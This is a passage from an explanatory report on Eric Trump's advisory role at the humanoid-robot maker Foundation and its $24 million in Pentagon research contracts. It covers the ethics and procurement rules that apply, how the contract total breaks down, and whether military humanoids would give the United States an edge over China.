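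No report describes a White House official requesting Foundation's contracts or military staff rushing them through. Five weeks after Eric Trump's interview, ProPublica published its Vulcan story and called it the first to link a federal agency's award directly to White House intervention. The Office of Strategic Capital, which arranged Vulcan's loan, can lend up to $200 billion, and people who have worked with it say its new leaders find companies more through their own networks than through applications. Foundation's money instead comes from research contracts with three separate services, so a single favour from the White House could not easily account for all of it.

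However, the public knew about Vulcan's loan for six months before it learned of Navarro's request. During that time, the Pentagon said that Donald Trump Jr. had played no role, and Vulcan's founder told reporters there had been no political favouritism. Reporters found out about the request from people inside the Pentagon and from its records. Nobody from the offices that fund Foundation has given a comparable account, and a few research contracts are less likely to attract that kind of investigation than the largest loan the Pentagon had ever offered.

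## The defence: a private investor who breaks no rule

The fullest reply to these complaints came in October 2026, when a spokesperson for both brothers responded to an ABC News analysis of their investments. The spokesperson said that they had spent decades in business before their father first ran for office, and that they chose investments on their own judgement and convictions. The spokesperson also said they "do not seek to influence, direct, or participate in any government decision", including decisions on procurement, awards and regulation, and called criticism of their investing "a deliberate distortion of the facts".

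The White House declined to comment to ABC, but its spokesperson Anna Kelly had already told The Washington Post that there were "no conflicts of interest". Joel Valdez, the acting Pentagon press secretary, said that no company gets preferential treatment and that investors and political ties play no part in funding decisions, according to Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026), an Italian version of the Post's July investigation. Foundation gave the Post no official comment, and Pathak did not answer ABC's questions about the contract or Eric Trump's part in the company. Foundation's May statement to CNBC, as eWeek relays it, covers when Eric Trump invested and his support for American manufacturing, but not how the company got its contracts.

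### A passive investor with a strategy title

In August, Trump Organization spokesperson Kimberly Benza had gone further than the October statement. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes her as saying that the brothers are passive minority investors with "absolutely no involvement" in the companies' daily operations, "strategic decisions" or management. That can't be true of Foundation if Eric Trump does the job of a chief strategy advisor, which is to advise on strategy. Benza may have been speaking loosely about 15 companies. Or the title may be largely ceremonial, in which case Foundation presented him on television as its strategist while getting little strategic advice from him, and his value to the company lies elsewhere.

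Eric Trump has described himself as one of many passive investors in the fund American Ventures. This may well be accurate, but it leaves out his position at Foundation.

The passive-investor defence works better for other companies than for Foundation, which Eric Trump advises. Aviv Shapira, the chief executive of the drone maker XTEND, told the Post that he had met Eric Trump only a few times and had never asked him for help. XTEND had announced a Pentagon contract three months before the brothers invested. Powerus told ABC that neither brother advises it and that they hold their interest indirectly, through American Ventures.

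The October statement, as ABC printed it, is easier to defend because it does not call the brothers passive. Eric Trump could advise Foundation on factories or fundraising without ever speaking to the Army. But the statement also denies that either brother seeks to influence any "other governmental process", which is hard to reconcile with remarks by Donald Trump Jr. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office quotes him as saying that he had helped craft some of the Pentagon's messaging and had looked for candidates for Pentagon jobs "who wanted to spend more on drones". Eric Trump is not known to have said anything similar, so the remarks weaken the joint denial more than his own position.

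### The case at its strongest

A defender can make a good case without calling Eric Trump a passive investor. He is an adult with his own career and no government post, so he has no official decisions to recuse himself from. It is ordinary for a wealthy American to invest in defence technology, particularly when both parties want the Pentagon to buy from smaller firms. Banning him from every company that sells to the government would shut him out of much of the economy because of an office his father holds.

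The Post's figures support this defence. Ten of the 15 companies it examined had done business with the government before the brothers invested, and eight had contracts under President Biden. Those ten, at least, did not need a Trump's money to start winning government work. The other five won their first contracts after the brothers had invested and while their father was president. That doesn't show favouritism, but those contracts need more explanation.

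Powerus told ABC that nobody in procurement "risks their career routing a contract to a company whose equipment doesn't work." This is persuasive when an army is buying finished equipment that has to protect soldiers. The argument is weaker for Foundation, whose contracts pay for research into what a humanoid robot might do. Disappointing results are normal in research and would be unlikely to end anyone's career.

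Earlier presidents and vice-presidents also had relatives in business. Il Foglio notes that Hunter Biden worked as a consultant while his father was vice-president, and that two sons of George H. W. Bush worked in the oil industry while he held the same office. But many Republicans who spent years calling Hunter Biden's business a scandal now say little about the Trump brothers.

### What the rules cover

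The main criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids an executive-branch officer or employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract or other particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. It also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor children, general partners and prospective employers, and of any organisation the official serves as an officer, director or employee. It does not list adult children. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison.

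Under section 202 of the same title, "officer" and "employee" in section 208 do not include the president. Congress wrote this into the statute in 1989, but the Justice Department had read the law the same way since 1974. It reasoned that a president who had to withdraw from every decision that affected his own property could not do the job the Constitution gives him. Eric Trump's shares therefore fall outside section 208 both because the president is exempt and because an adult son's shares do not count as his father's. Congress would have to change both rules to cover them.

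The regulation 5 CFR 2635.502 deals with the appearance of partiality. It applies when an employee has a "covered relationship" with someone who is, or represents, a party to a matter. Close relatives of any age are covered, as are organisations for which the employee's spouse, parent or child works, including as a consultant. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should stay out of the matter unless an ethics official authorises them to take part. Employees worried about some other circumstance should follow the same procedure. A breach can lead to discipline but is not by itself a crime, and this rule does not apply to the president either.

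The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has long barred contracting officers from knowingly awarding contracts to government employees or to firms those employees own or control, with rare exceptions. The ban does not cover firms that officials' relatives own. The regulation defines improper influence broadly, as anything that tends to make an official act on a contract for reasons other than its merits.

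Two procurement statutes can apply even to people outside government. One requires a company seeking a larger negotiated contract to promise that it has not agreed to pay anyone a commission for obtaining the award, except genuine employees and established selling agencies. The other, the Procurement Integrity Act, forbids officials to disclose competitors' proposals or the government's evaluation material before an award, and forbids anyone else to knowingly obtain them.

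The Ethics in Government Act requires the president and senior officials to publish their financial interests and those of their spouses and dependent children. Many contracting officers file confidential reports instead. A child counts as dependent if they are a dependant for tax purposes, or if they are unmarried, under 21 and living in the official's household. Eric Trump is 42 and married, so his father does not have to report Eric's shares.

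### One contract, four parties

Suppose an Army contracting officer is choosing among Foundation and two competitors for another research contract. The officer has no personal tie to any of the companies, and the president takes no part. Eric Trump owns shares in Foundation and advises it on strategy but has no contact with the Army. If the officer picks Foundation on the merits, nobody has broken any of these rules. The table gives examples of conduct that would break them.

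| Rule | The president | Eric Trump | The contracting officer | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Exempt | Not covered without a government post | Choosing the winner while knowingly owning Foundation shares, or while a spouse or minor child does | Not covered |
| Impartiality rule | Exempt | Not covered | Taking part without clearance when a son or daughter advises Foundation | Not covered |
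| Ban on contracts with officials' firms | Does not award contracts | His shares don't count | Knowingly choosing a firm that government employees control | Ineligible if government employees control it |
| Ban on commissions | Not covered | Would be the person paid | Not covered | Promising him a percentage of any contract he obtains |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Coverage uncertain | Knowingly obtaining a competitor's proposal | Leaking one | Knowingly obtaining one |
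| Bribery law | Taking a payment in return for the award | Offering an official a payment for it | Accepting one | Offering one |
| Financial disclosure | Hiding his own stake, or that of his wife or a dependent child | Files nothing | The same, if required to file | Files nothing about him |

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity would make it hard to prosecute a president for bribery that involved an official act.

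Under the impartiality rule, a contracting officer whose own 42-year-old son was Foundation's chief strategy advisor would normally have to step aside or get permission to continue. When the president's son has the job, the rule imposes no duty on the president, and the officer has no family tie to report. The officer could still tell an ethics official that the connection might make people doubt the decision. But handing the work to a colleague would not help much, because everyone in the Pentagon works for the same president.

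Section 208 also would not stop the president from phoning the Army and asking it to choose Foundation. An officer who agreed for that reason would breach the duty of federal employees to act impartially and give no private organisation preferential treatment. The rules therefore rely on the officer to refuse, which is hard for a subordinate of the president.

### Lawful and unfair

Kelly's statement that there are "no conflicts of interest" is defensible if a conflict means a breach of section 208, since a president cannot breach it. It is wrong in the ordinary sense of the phrase, which Warren's objection relies on. Legality is a defence against a criminal accusation, but it doesn't answer a complaint that the law is too permissive, or that taxpayers and rival companies have no way of knowing whether a decision was fair.

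It is also too early to say that Eric Trump has broken no rule, though he is not known to have broken one. Whether Foundation has kept its promise about commissions depends on what it agreed to pay him, which is secret. A percentage of each contract he brought in would probably break that promise. Shares given in return for introductions, as at Space-Eyes, would not obviously break it if he kept them regardless of what the Pentagon decided.

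The rules on inside information raise a similar difficulty. *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes the president as saying that his children "have inside information" in "almost anything they do". The remark is too general to be evidence that Eric Trump saw a competitor's proposal, but it is awkward coming from his father.

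The Pentagon's inspector general may look into some of this. On 20 November Moring's office opened an audit of awards to defence technology startups. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks After Trump Sons-Linked Firms Secured $3.2B* (2026) connects it to the lawmakers' concerns. According to *Trump threatens contractors with blacklisting over congressional disclosures* (2026), on the advocacy site YAC News, auditors will check whether awards complied with the laws against improper influence and whether officials protected non-public information. The announcement names no company. The auditors will prioritise high-value awards in rare-earth minerals, drones, artificial intelligence and rocketry, so they may never examine a few research contracts for humanoid robots.

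On the same day, the president signed an order that will make it harder for Congress to check the defence. Under Executive Order 14438, a contractor that receives a congressional request about its dealings with the executive branch must immediately tell its contracting agency and the White House, YAC News reports. It must then coordinate its reply with both and withhold anything they consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts or its right to bid for new ones. If Garcia asks Foundation in 2027 how it got its contracts, the company will have to consult the White House, which is run by its advisor's father, before it replies. The defence may still be true, but it relies on there being nothing to find, and it is less convincing when the White House can restrict what Congress sees.

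### Proposals to change the rules

In June 2026 Warren proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have stopped the Office of Strategic Capital from investing in companies in which top officials or their immediate families have a significant stake. NOTUS's *Republicans Block Pentagon Investment Ban Aimed at Trump Family* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected it by 14 votes to 13, along party lines. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said, "It just seemed like a shot at the president." But a House committee approved similar language about investments under the Defense Production Act with support from both parties.

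Warren did not rule out trying again on the Senate floor. But by September, senators had voted not to take up the bill there, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO expected that House and Senate negotiators might work from the committee's text, which lacks her ban.

Several other bills would not reach Eric Trump:

- GovInfo's *Ban on Self-Interested Contracting Act* (2025), which Garcia co-sponsored, is aimed at special government employees, who serve the government temporarily or part-time. The House referred it to committee in December 2025.
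- A 2026 draft from Representative Raskin's office (2026) has a section on contracts by the president, vice-president or a cabinet member, and its title does not mention their relatives.
- A House bill of March 2026 would impose new ethics duties and restrict stock trading by the president and others, but GovInfo's *Conflict of Interests*, an index of legislation, shows that it extends only to spouses and dependent children.

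One proposal does cover adult children. Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the *ETHICAL Procurement Act* (2025) on 12 December 2025. It would forbid the defense secretary to sign, renew or extend a contract for a company's goods or services if a member of the president's immediate family, which includes any child, is an officer, director or partner there. The ban would also apply if the relative has a "significant ownership interest" or would gain substantially from the contract. As of June, LegiList's bill-tracking page, *ETHICAL Procurement Act*, still listed referral to the House Armed Services Committee as the latest action. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, Horsford will have to introduce it again.

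Even that bill might not stop Foundation's contracts. An outside advisor is not clearly an officer, director or partner, so the ban would probably depend on the size of Eric Trump's stake or his gain from the contract. The defense secretary, another of President Trump's appointees, would decide whether either was large enough.

Kathleen Clark, the ethics lawyer who warned about pressure on officials, does not want a law against presidential relatives doing business with government contractors. She told the Post that so many companies seek contracts that lawmakers would struggle to draw a clear line. This supports the defence, but Clark also thinks the brothers should voluntarily stay out of this kind of business.

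Other ethics experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer suggest that the brothers should avoid only companies whose primary business is seeking government contracts. Foundation would be a borderline case because it leases robots to factories and also develops them for the armed forces.

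## What the $24 million consists of and whether Eric Trump influenced it

The $24 million is Foundation's total for several research contracts, not the value of a contract the Pentagon awarded in April 2026. The figure was in print before Eric Trump went on Fox Business to promote it.

In February, NBC Bay Area found at least $18 million in contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy in federal contracting data, eWeek reported on the 26th. In March, TIME gave the combined total as $24 million. On 3 April, Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* called the $24 million a "deal" that Foundation had "recently inked". In the Fox Business interview on 23 April, Bartiromo presented it as a single new contract that Foundation had "just secured", according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026).

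The difference matters because a new contract weeks after Eric Trump became chief strategy advisor would suggest that his name had helped, while older research contracts do not. His critics in Congress nevertheless accepted the Fox version, so the publicity for Foundation made the case against him look stronger than the contracts do.

### WIRED's finding

In July 2026 WIRED magazine reported that Foundation, when asked for details of the $24 million, described five contracts. It had inherited two from Boardwalk Robotics, which it acquired in 2024, and three had come through the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit research institute in Pensacola. WIRED saw no new money that Foundation had won independently.

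Boardwalk and IHMC had close ties long before Foundation existed. The BBC article carried by Hiru News says that Foundation acquired an IHMC spin-out company for part of its core technology, and this is evidently Boardwalk. IHMC's *Nadia Humanoid Project* names Boardwalk among the collaborators on Nadia, a humanoid robot partly funded by the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Laboratory and NASA. Buying Boardwalk gave Foundation a few contracts and a working relationship with a laboratory that the armed forces already funded.

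In Wilkins's simpler account, the $24 million reportedly resulted from the Boardwalk acquisition. Foundation's military business did begin with that acquisition, but Boardwalk's own contracts are much too small to make up the total, and IHMC won its largest known humanoid contract afterward.

### How SBIR and subcontracts work

Small Business Innovation Research, or SBIR, is a US programme that pays small firms for research the government wants. An agency publishes a list of topics and invites proposals. Under the Department of Defense's *SBIR 23.3 Program Broad Agency Announcement* (2023), for example, firms had four weeks to submit. The winners get a small Phase I award to find out whether an idea is feasible. Phase II pays them to develop it, often as far as a prototype. Normally only Phase I winners can apply for Phase II, and agencies judge their proposals on the Phase I results, technical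 merit and commercial potential (HigherGov, *Safe Falling and Failing For Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

In Phase III, an agency uses money from outside the SBIR budget to buy something based on the earlier research. It may award the contract without a new competition because the firm has already competed in an earlier phase. Phase III contracts can also be far larger than earlier ones. EnvZone's *Award Record* describes one worth up to $100 million that the drone maker Firestorm Labs received without competition. The Air Force committed only $5,000 of this when it made the award, so a contract's maximum value can be a very poor guide to what a company has earned from it.

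Foundation's contracts include a Phase III award, according to TIME. An agency can buy related work from a firm with such an award without asking others to bid, but the award does not put the firm on any list of approved suppliers. TIME's description of Foundation as effectively an approved military vendor is therefore misleading, as is the term "pre‑approved supplier" in Particle.news' *Eric Trump Touts $24 Million Pentagon Robotics Deal on Fox*.

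Under a subcontract, the government pays one organisation, the prime contractor, which hires others to do part of the work. The prime contractor is responsible to the agency for the results and generally chooses its subcontractors and agrees their pay.

Foundation's $24 million would be misleading if it included the full value of IHMC's contracts, as a recent Air Force purchase illustrates. On 1 December 2026 the Air Force awarded Asylon Robotics $1,999,698 to connect Digit, a humanoid made by Agility, to the drones and four-legged robots that inspect aircraft at a base in Georgia. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) explains that Asylon is the prime contractor and Agility supplies the hardware. The Air Force is mainly paying for software that would let one person supervise five or more robots. Agility will presumably be paid for Digit, but it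 could not accurately say that it had won a $2 million Air Force contract.

### What federal records account for

Focal News found no $24 million contract with Foundation in federal spending records. Boardwalk, now a Foundation subsidiary, holds four contracts worth a combined $3.22 million, or about 13% of the $24 million. A parent company can fairly count its subsidiary's contracts as its own, so the absence of Foundation's name does not make its claim false, but most of the $24 million remains unexplained.

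Three Boardwalk awards are identifiable:

- In October 2020 the Army gave Boardwalk a Phase I award of $111,359 for SupplyBot, a humanoid that would carry supplies to soldiers in places vehicles can't reach. According to Inknowvation's *SupplyBot* (2021), it was supposed to climb ladders, open doors and crawl through windows. The work ended a year later, and the entry lists no Phase II award.
- In July 2023 NASA gave Boardwalk a Phase I award of $156,499 for software to help robots recognise and grasp objects. The government's SBIR website has the entry, *Handler* (2023). NASA is not part of the Pentagon, so this money does not belong in the $24 million.
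- At an unreported date the Air Force gave Boardwalk an SBIR award of about $1.8 million, which Foundation inherited, according to The Next Web.

If all three are among the four contracts in the spending records, the fourth is worth about $1.15 million. The Army and NASA projects had both finished before Foundation was founded in April 2024, so it could inherit their results but not an active contract. That would leave two contracts, together worth about $2.95 million, and Foundation also described two inherited contracts to WIRED. The three contracts that came through IHMC would then have to account for the other $21 million or so.

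One IHMC contract is large enough to account for the $24 million. The Office of Naval Research signed it on 21 August 2025 for SquadBot V3, a "high performance humanoid for urban outdoor operations". HigherGov (2025) lists its maximum value as $24,817,299. This appears to be the contract of about $24 million that Focal News mentions alongside Boardwalk's four.

Foundation's $24 million figure doesn't quite match the Navy contract. The contract's maximum would normally round to $25 million, and adding Boardwalk's contracts brings the total to about $28 million. Foundation also says that its $24 million comes from three services. It may be counting only the part of IHMC's work that it expects to do, which would be reasonable, or it may be wrongly presenting IHMC's contract as its own. A value for each of the five contracts would show how Foundation reached its total.

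| Contract | Agency | Date | Amount | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupplyBot, SBIR Phase I | Army | October 2020 to October 2021 | $111,359 | Boardwalk |
| Handler, SBIR Phase I | NASA | July 2023 to February 2024 | $156,499 | Boardwalk |
| SBIR award inherited by Foundation | Air Force | By the end of 2024 | About $1.8 million | Boardwalk |
| Fourth Boardwalk contract | Unknown | Unknown | About $1.15 million, by subtraction | Boardwalk |
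| SquadBot V3 | Navy | Signed August 2025 | $1,255,777 committed, up to $24,817,299 | IHMC |

When the Navy signed the SquadBot contract, it committed about 5% of the maximum value. That amount plus Boardwalk's contracts, excluding NASA's, comes to about $4.3 million, or 18% of the $24 million. This estimate favors Foundation because it counts everything the Navy had committed to IHMC as Foundation's money. The rest of the $24 million could come from IHMC's two other contracts or from future payments the government had not yet promised.

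HigherGov lists no subcontracts under the SquadBot contract, but the list may be incomplete because prime contractors report their own subcontracts, sometimes late. IHMC must have a plan for sharing work with other firms, particularly small ones, but the plan does not show that IHMC has hired Boardwalk or Foundation.

NBC Bay Area's lower total of $18 million raises the same problem. If Boardwalk's contracts are worth $3.22 million, almost $15 million must belong to another organisation or consist of possible future payments.

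There is some reason to doubt Foundation's own figures. In 2024, General Motors denied claims Foundation had made about it, including one of a $300 million order, according to The Next Web. LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" that the marketing materials existed.

### What the Navy paid for

The SquadBot money also does not seem to have paid for the Phantom, the robot Fox viewers heard about. Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2026), which announces a talk by IHMC's Robert Griffin, says the SquadBot programme led to two of the institute's own humanoids, Nadia and Alex. Rick's Blog's *IHMC Unveils Alex* describes Alex as a multiyear project with funding from the Office of Naval Research.

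The BBC article carried by Hiru News describes IHMC's military-funded humanoid projects as focused on non-combat uses. Foundation may benefit from them by supplying parts or by using what IHMC learns, but neither would amount to a Pentagon order to test Phantoms for breaching enemy doors. TIME listed the planned door-breaching tests with the Marine Corps in addition to the research contracts, and Fox seems to have merged the two.

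It is unclear how far the armed forces had tested the Phantom by mid-2026. In June, the BBC reported Pathak's remarks about weapons-handling trials, while eWeek reported that Foundation hoped to begin testing its robots with the US military within 12 to 18 months. Both may be true if the trials so far consist of laboratory work, with tests among troops to follow. Either way, the $24 million is weak evidence that the Pentagon has examined the Phantom and decided it is worth buying.

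### Did he help win the first awards?

Almost certainly not, as far as the dated contracts are concerned. By Foundation's own account, Eric Trump invested in early 2026 and became an advisor after that. All the contracts with known dates are older:

- The Army's SupplyBot award came in October 2020, during his father's first term. However, Foundation did not exist for another three and a half years, and Boardwalk had no known connection to the Trumps.
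- NASA made its award in 2023, under President Biden.
- Boardwalk already had the Air Force award when Foundation bought it in 2024, before Trump returned to office.
- The Navy signed the SquadBot V3 contract seven months into Trump's second term, but at least four months before his son invested.

The Navy contract is the only one of these that leaves room for suspicion. To have influenced it, Eric Trump would have had to lobby for IHMC, a non-profit institute, on behalf of a startup in which he did not yet own shares. There is no evidence that he did, and the Navy had an obvious reason to choose IHMC, since it had helped fund the institute's earlier humanoids. HigherGov also lists a full and open competition with 99 bids. Those were probably all the proposals the Navy received under a broad call for research, as 99 institutions are unlikely to have offered to build the same humanoid. Still,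 IHMC had to submit a proposal through a process open to others.

The other IHMC contracts and Boardwalk's fourth are harder to assess without dates, as is the difference between the $18 million NBC Bay Area reported in late February and the $24 million TIME reported in March. If the armed forces awarded another $6 million in between, it was around the time Eric Trump joined Foundation. More likely, NBC and the company counted differently. NBC said "at least" $18 million, and federal databases can omit subcontracts or show only part of a contract's possible value.

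WIRED's finding also makes a new award less likely but does not rule one out, because Foundation could have received extra work through IHMC without winning any money itself. An award to IHMC in those weeks would be worth examining.

The defence is incomplete because only Foundation has said when Eric Trump invested, and an investor normally talks to a company before buying its shares. Messages showing that he was helping Pathak in the summer of 2025 would make the SquadBot contract worth investigating. Without such evidence, the charge that he brought Foundation its existing contracts is very weak.

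### Could he affect extensions?

The contract's age is much weaker evidence against Eric Trump's influence if most of the money depends on later decisions. After its first payment, the Navy had $23.6 million left to commit on SquadBot V3, almost as much as the $24 million total Foundation claimed. The contract was due to end on 20 August 2026, so the Navy would have had to extend it to use the rest. By then, Eric Trump had been publicly known as Foundation's advisor for five months.

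An extension would not by itself suggest favouritism. The Navy has supported IHMC's humanoids through several versions, and its researchers may want another year with a robot they have spent millions developing. The money would also go to IHMC first, and Foundation would gain only if IHMC gave it work. Officials who wanted to help Eric Trump would need to know that Foundation was involved.

A change in Foundation's share would be a more telling sign. Suppose IHMC had planned to build most of the robot itself, but after March 2026 the Navy encouraged it to buy parts from Foundation. The president's son would then gain from a new decision, even though the contract number and original date stayed the same. There might also be a good technical reason for the change, such as better motors in the Phantom. Investigators would need IHMC's original budget and any later changes to tell the difference.

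IHMC could also feel pressure without the Navy's involvement. A laboratory that relies on federal research money might hesitate to drop a supplier that the president's son advises, even if the supplier were late or short of cash. Nobody has reported that this happened, but a search for improper orders inside the Pentagon could miss it because the decision would be the institute's.

Extensions of Boardwalk's own contracts would benefit Foundation more directly, because its subsidiary deals with the government itself, but they involve less money. The largest known contract is an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, which would matter more to a startup struggling to pay its staff than to the Air Force. Officials could reasonably extend it if the research was going well.

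### Could he affect follow-on purchases?

Foundation could earn far more from selling robots than from research. Pathak says the government pays $300,000 per robot. At that price, an order for 80 would be worth $24 million. Any such order would come after Eric Trump's investment and appointment, so the age of Boardwalk's contracts would not rebut a claim that he influenced it.

The company was seeking more military work around the time he became involved. In February it said it was talking to officials tied to President Trump about a larger military role for its robots, possibly including arming them, according to eWeek. Wilkins reports that Pathak has also said Foundation was talking to "almost all national security government bodies". Companies that want government business have to speak to officials, and nothing suggests that Eric Trump attended these talks. But he could more plausibly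 have influenced them than contracts that other organisations won before he arrived.

Phase III expands this opportunity. If the Army wanted Phantoms to carry supplies, Foundation could argue that they grew out of Boardwalk's research on SupplyBot. The argument would have some merit, since SupplyBot was also a humanoid meant to open doors and climb stairs, and Foundation acquired part of its core technology when it bought Boardwalk. If officials agreed, the Army could buy the robots without inviting Agility or Tesla to compete.

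The link to the earlier research would be less obvious for a robot that breaches doors with explosives or fires a rifle. An official would have to decide whether it still counted as a continuation of that research. If the official said yes, outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was an honest technical judgement or a favour to the president's son. There would be no competing bids to show whether another company offered a better robot or a lower price.

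Agencies can compare suppliers before they use Phase III. In July 2026 Asylon received a $2.34 million Phase III contract to inspect aircraft, after six finalists presented their technology at a showcase the year before, according to SBCC's *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection Modernization* (2026). A similar trial of several humanoids would show the armed forces whether they should choose Foundation's Phantom. If so, they would have a reason to buy it that had nothing to do with Eric Trump, which would make the purchase much easier to defend.

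There is no sign so far of a large follow-on purchase. The Air Force's award in December involved Agility's humanoid robot, which shows that the Air Force could bring a humanoid into its operations without using the company Eric Trump advises. This is only modest evidence against favouritism, because Asylon already had robots at the base and Foundation may not have sought the work.

In June 2026 the Air Force invited small firms with up to 500 employees to submit proposals by 22 July for helping humanoids fall safely, according to HigherGov. Hiru News reported that the Army was also running a contest for humanoids that could eventually support soldiers. If Foundation wins money from either, officials will have chosen it with Eric Trump's role already public. The scores they gave its rivals will then be better evidence of whether he had influence than the date of any contract Foundation inherited.

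## Whether humanoid robots would give the United States a battlefield edge over China

If the armed forces buy Phantoms in large numbers, they will probably give the reason Eric Trump and Pathak gave on Fox Business, that the country needs such robots to stay ahead of China. That is a good reason only if China's lead in humanoids has military value, a humanoid can do some job in war better than a drone or a tracked vehicle, and Foundation can build one that works. China leads in making humanoids, but the evidence for those three conditions is weaker.

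### China's lead

Omdia's estimate of China's share implies that China shipped roughly 11,700 humanoids in 2025 and all other countries combined shipped 1,300. There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the gap is unlikely to have closed. Unitree's target of up to 20,000 would by itself exceed the 2025 world total. But humanoid makers do miss their targets. Foundation planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026, according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025), and had deployed about ten by September.

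There is much less evidence that China's military uses humanoids. China has publicly funded military robotics programmes, but the extent of its trials is unclear, according to The Next Web. In February, humanoids from four Chinese startups performed martial arts, flips and weapon routines on the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year gala, eWeek reported. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* lists manufacturing, commercial services and "specialized work" as uses for a new humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0. Specialised work could mean firefighting or soldiering, so neither this list nor a rehearsed television show is strong evidence of military use.

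Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which advises on humanoid robots and runs a marketplace for them, told the BBC it was "fanciful" to think that China could turn its robots into effective fighters if a war over Taiwan began today. He added that this might change in five or ten years.

If humanoid robots became important in war, China could make military ones quickly, because it builds nine in ten of the world's humanoids and already has the suppliers, engineers and production lines. That is a reason for Washington to pay attention, but it also makes an American edge less likely. If both countries had military humanoids, China could probably replace its losses faster, and $24 million in research contracts would do very little to change that.

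Pathak says Foundation already buys most of the MK-2's components in the United States and allied countries, according to *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. That may be useful, because an American army could hardly rely on Chinese motors in a war with China. But "most" leaves some parts unaccounted for, and the robot won't work without them.

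### Humanoids, drones and wheels

The Pentagon has been interested in humanoids for years. DARPA, its research agency, funded major contests for them between 2012 and 2015, and the Army's xTechHumanoids programme now funds technology relevant to "militarized humanoid capabilities", WIRED reports. A Pentagon spokesman told TIME, in a story reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), that the department "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes" that could work beside troops in complex and dangerous places. These are research efforts, and no American service is known to have set out how many humanoids it wants or what they must carry, as it would if it had decided it needed them.

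Independent analysts disagree about whether the benefits of a human shape justify the difficulty of building it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that cities have stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors designed for human movement. A humanoid might therefore do better there than a tracked or four-legged robot. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that making robots look like humans is complex and expensive, and that Ukraine has shown the need to adapt fast and "manufacture quickly and cheaply". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do.

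Whether humanoid robots would give an edge depends partly on the job. In resupply, they face strong competition from the ground robots that already carry supplies to the front in Ukraine. A wheeled robot does not fall over when a motor fails, and it uses no power to stay upright. A humanoid has about 20 motors, and a minor fault in one can disable it. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* prices a Phantom at about $150,000, which is a lot for a machine that carries 44 pounds. Legs would help mainly at the end of the trip, if the supplies had to go down a ladder or over rubble that stops a vehicle.

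Drones are the obvious choice for most reconnaissance. Some Ukrainian drones can fly through windows, which weakens the claim that only a walking robot can look inside a building. LeBlanc's example of a low bunker is a stronger argument for walking robots, since a drone may have no room to fly there. But a scout does not need hands, and Fankhauser points out that four-legged robots cross difficult ground faster and more efficiently than humanoids.

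The human shape is most useful for entering a building, where a robot may have to turn a handle, climb stairs, move a chair and use a ladder. Few other machines could do all of this, but it is also what current humanoid robots do worst. Fankhauser says today's commercial humanoids can barely handle warehouse packing, let alone open a door.

Ukraine's government has more experience with robots in war than almost anyone, and it considers humanoids promising enough to spend some money on. In July 2026 its defence technology agency, Brave1, announced a grant competition for humanoids made in Ukraine. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, argued that drones now saturate the battlefield and that ground robots should be the next step in holding positions, according to *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*. The head of Brave1 said the aim was to reduce the risk to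 soldiers, according to Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military*.

Ukraine plans to spend little on humanoids. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* puts the whole planned round of grants at just over 100 million hryvnias (roughly $2 million), which also covers aerial buggies, laser air defence, radars and protection against glide bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* calls this the first state programme to treat combat humanoids as a separate category, which is doubtful given xTechHumanoids. The same article concludes that on Ukraine's battlefield "wheels still win". Ukraine's decision is a reason to fund humanoid research as a sideline, which is roughly what the Pentagon already does.

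A war with China might not look like the one in Ukraine, either. A fight over Taiwan would probably begin at sea and in the air, where humanoids would have no role. TIME's example of an unmanned weapon in such a crisis is a submersible sent against a Chinese blockade. Humanoids would become relevant if the fighting reached Taiwan's cities, which have many stairwells and basements like those Bondar describes.

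### The Phantom's specifications

Foundation's robot changed a lot between spring 2026, when Eric Trump was promoting it, and the launch of the MK-2 in November. The table also includes Atlas, an American industrial humanoid that weighs about as much as the MK-2, with figures from Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026).

| | MK-1 | MK-2 as promised, March to June | MK-2 as launched, November | Atlas |
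|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 9 in or 5 ft 11 in | Not given | 6 ft | About 6 ft 2 in |
| Weight | 176 lb | Not given | About 195 lb | 198 lb |
| Load | 44 lb in most accounts | 175 lb, later 88 lb | Up to 200 lb | 66 lb sustained, 110 lb briefly |
| Battery life | Too short for long deployments | About 6 hours | 4 to 6 hours, less at full load | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Water and dust | No protection | Protected | IP67 | IP67 |
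| Gets up after a fall | No | Yes | A design aim | Not stated |

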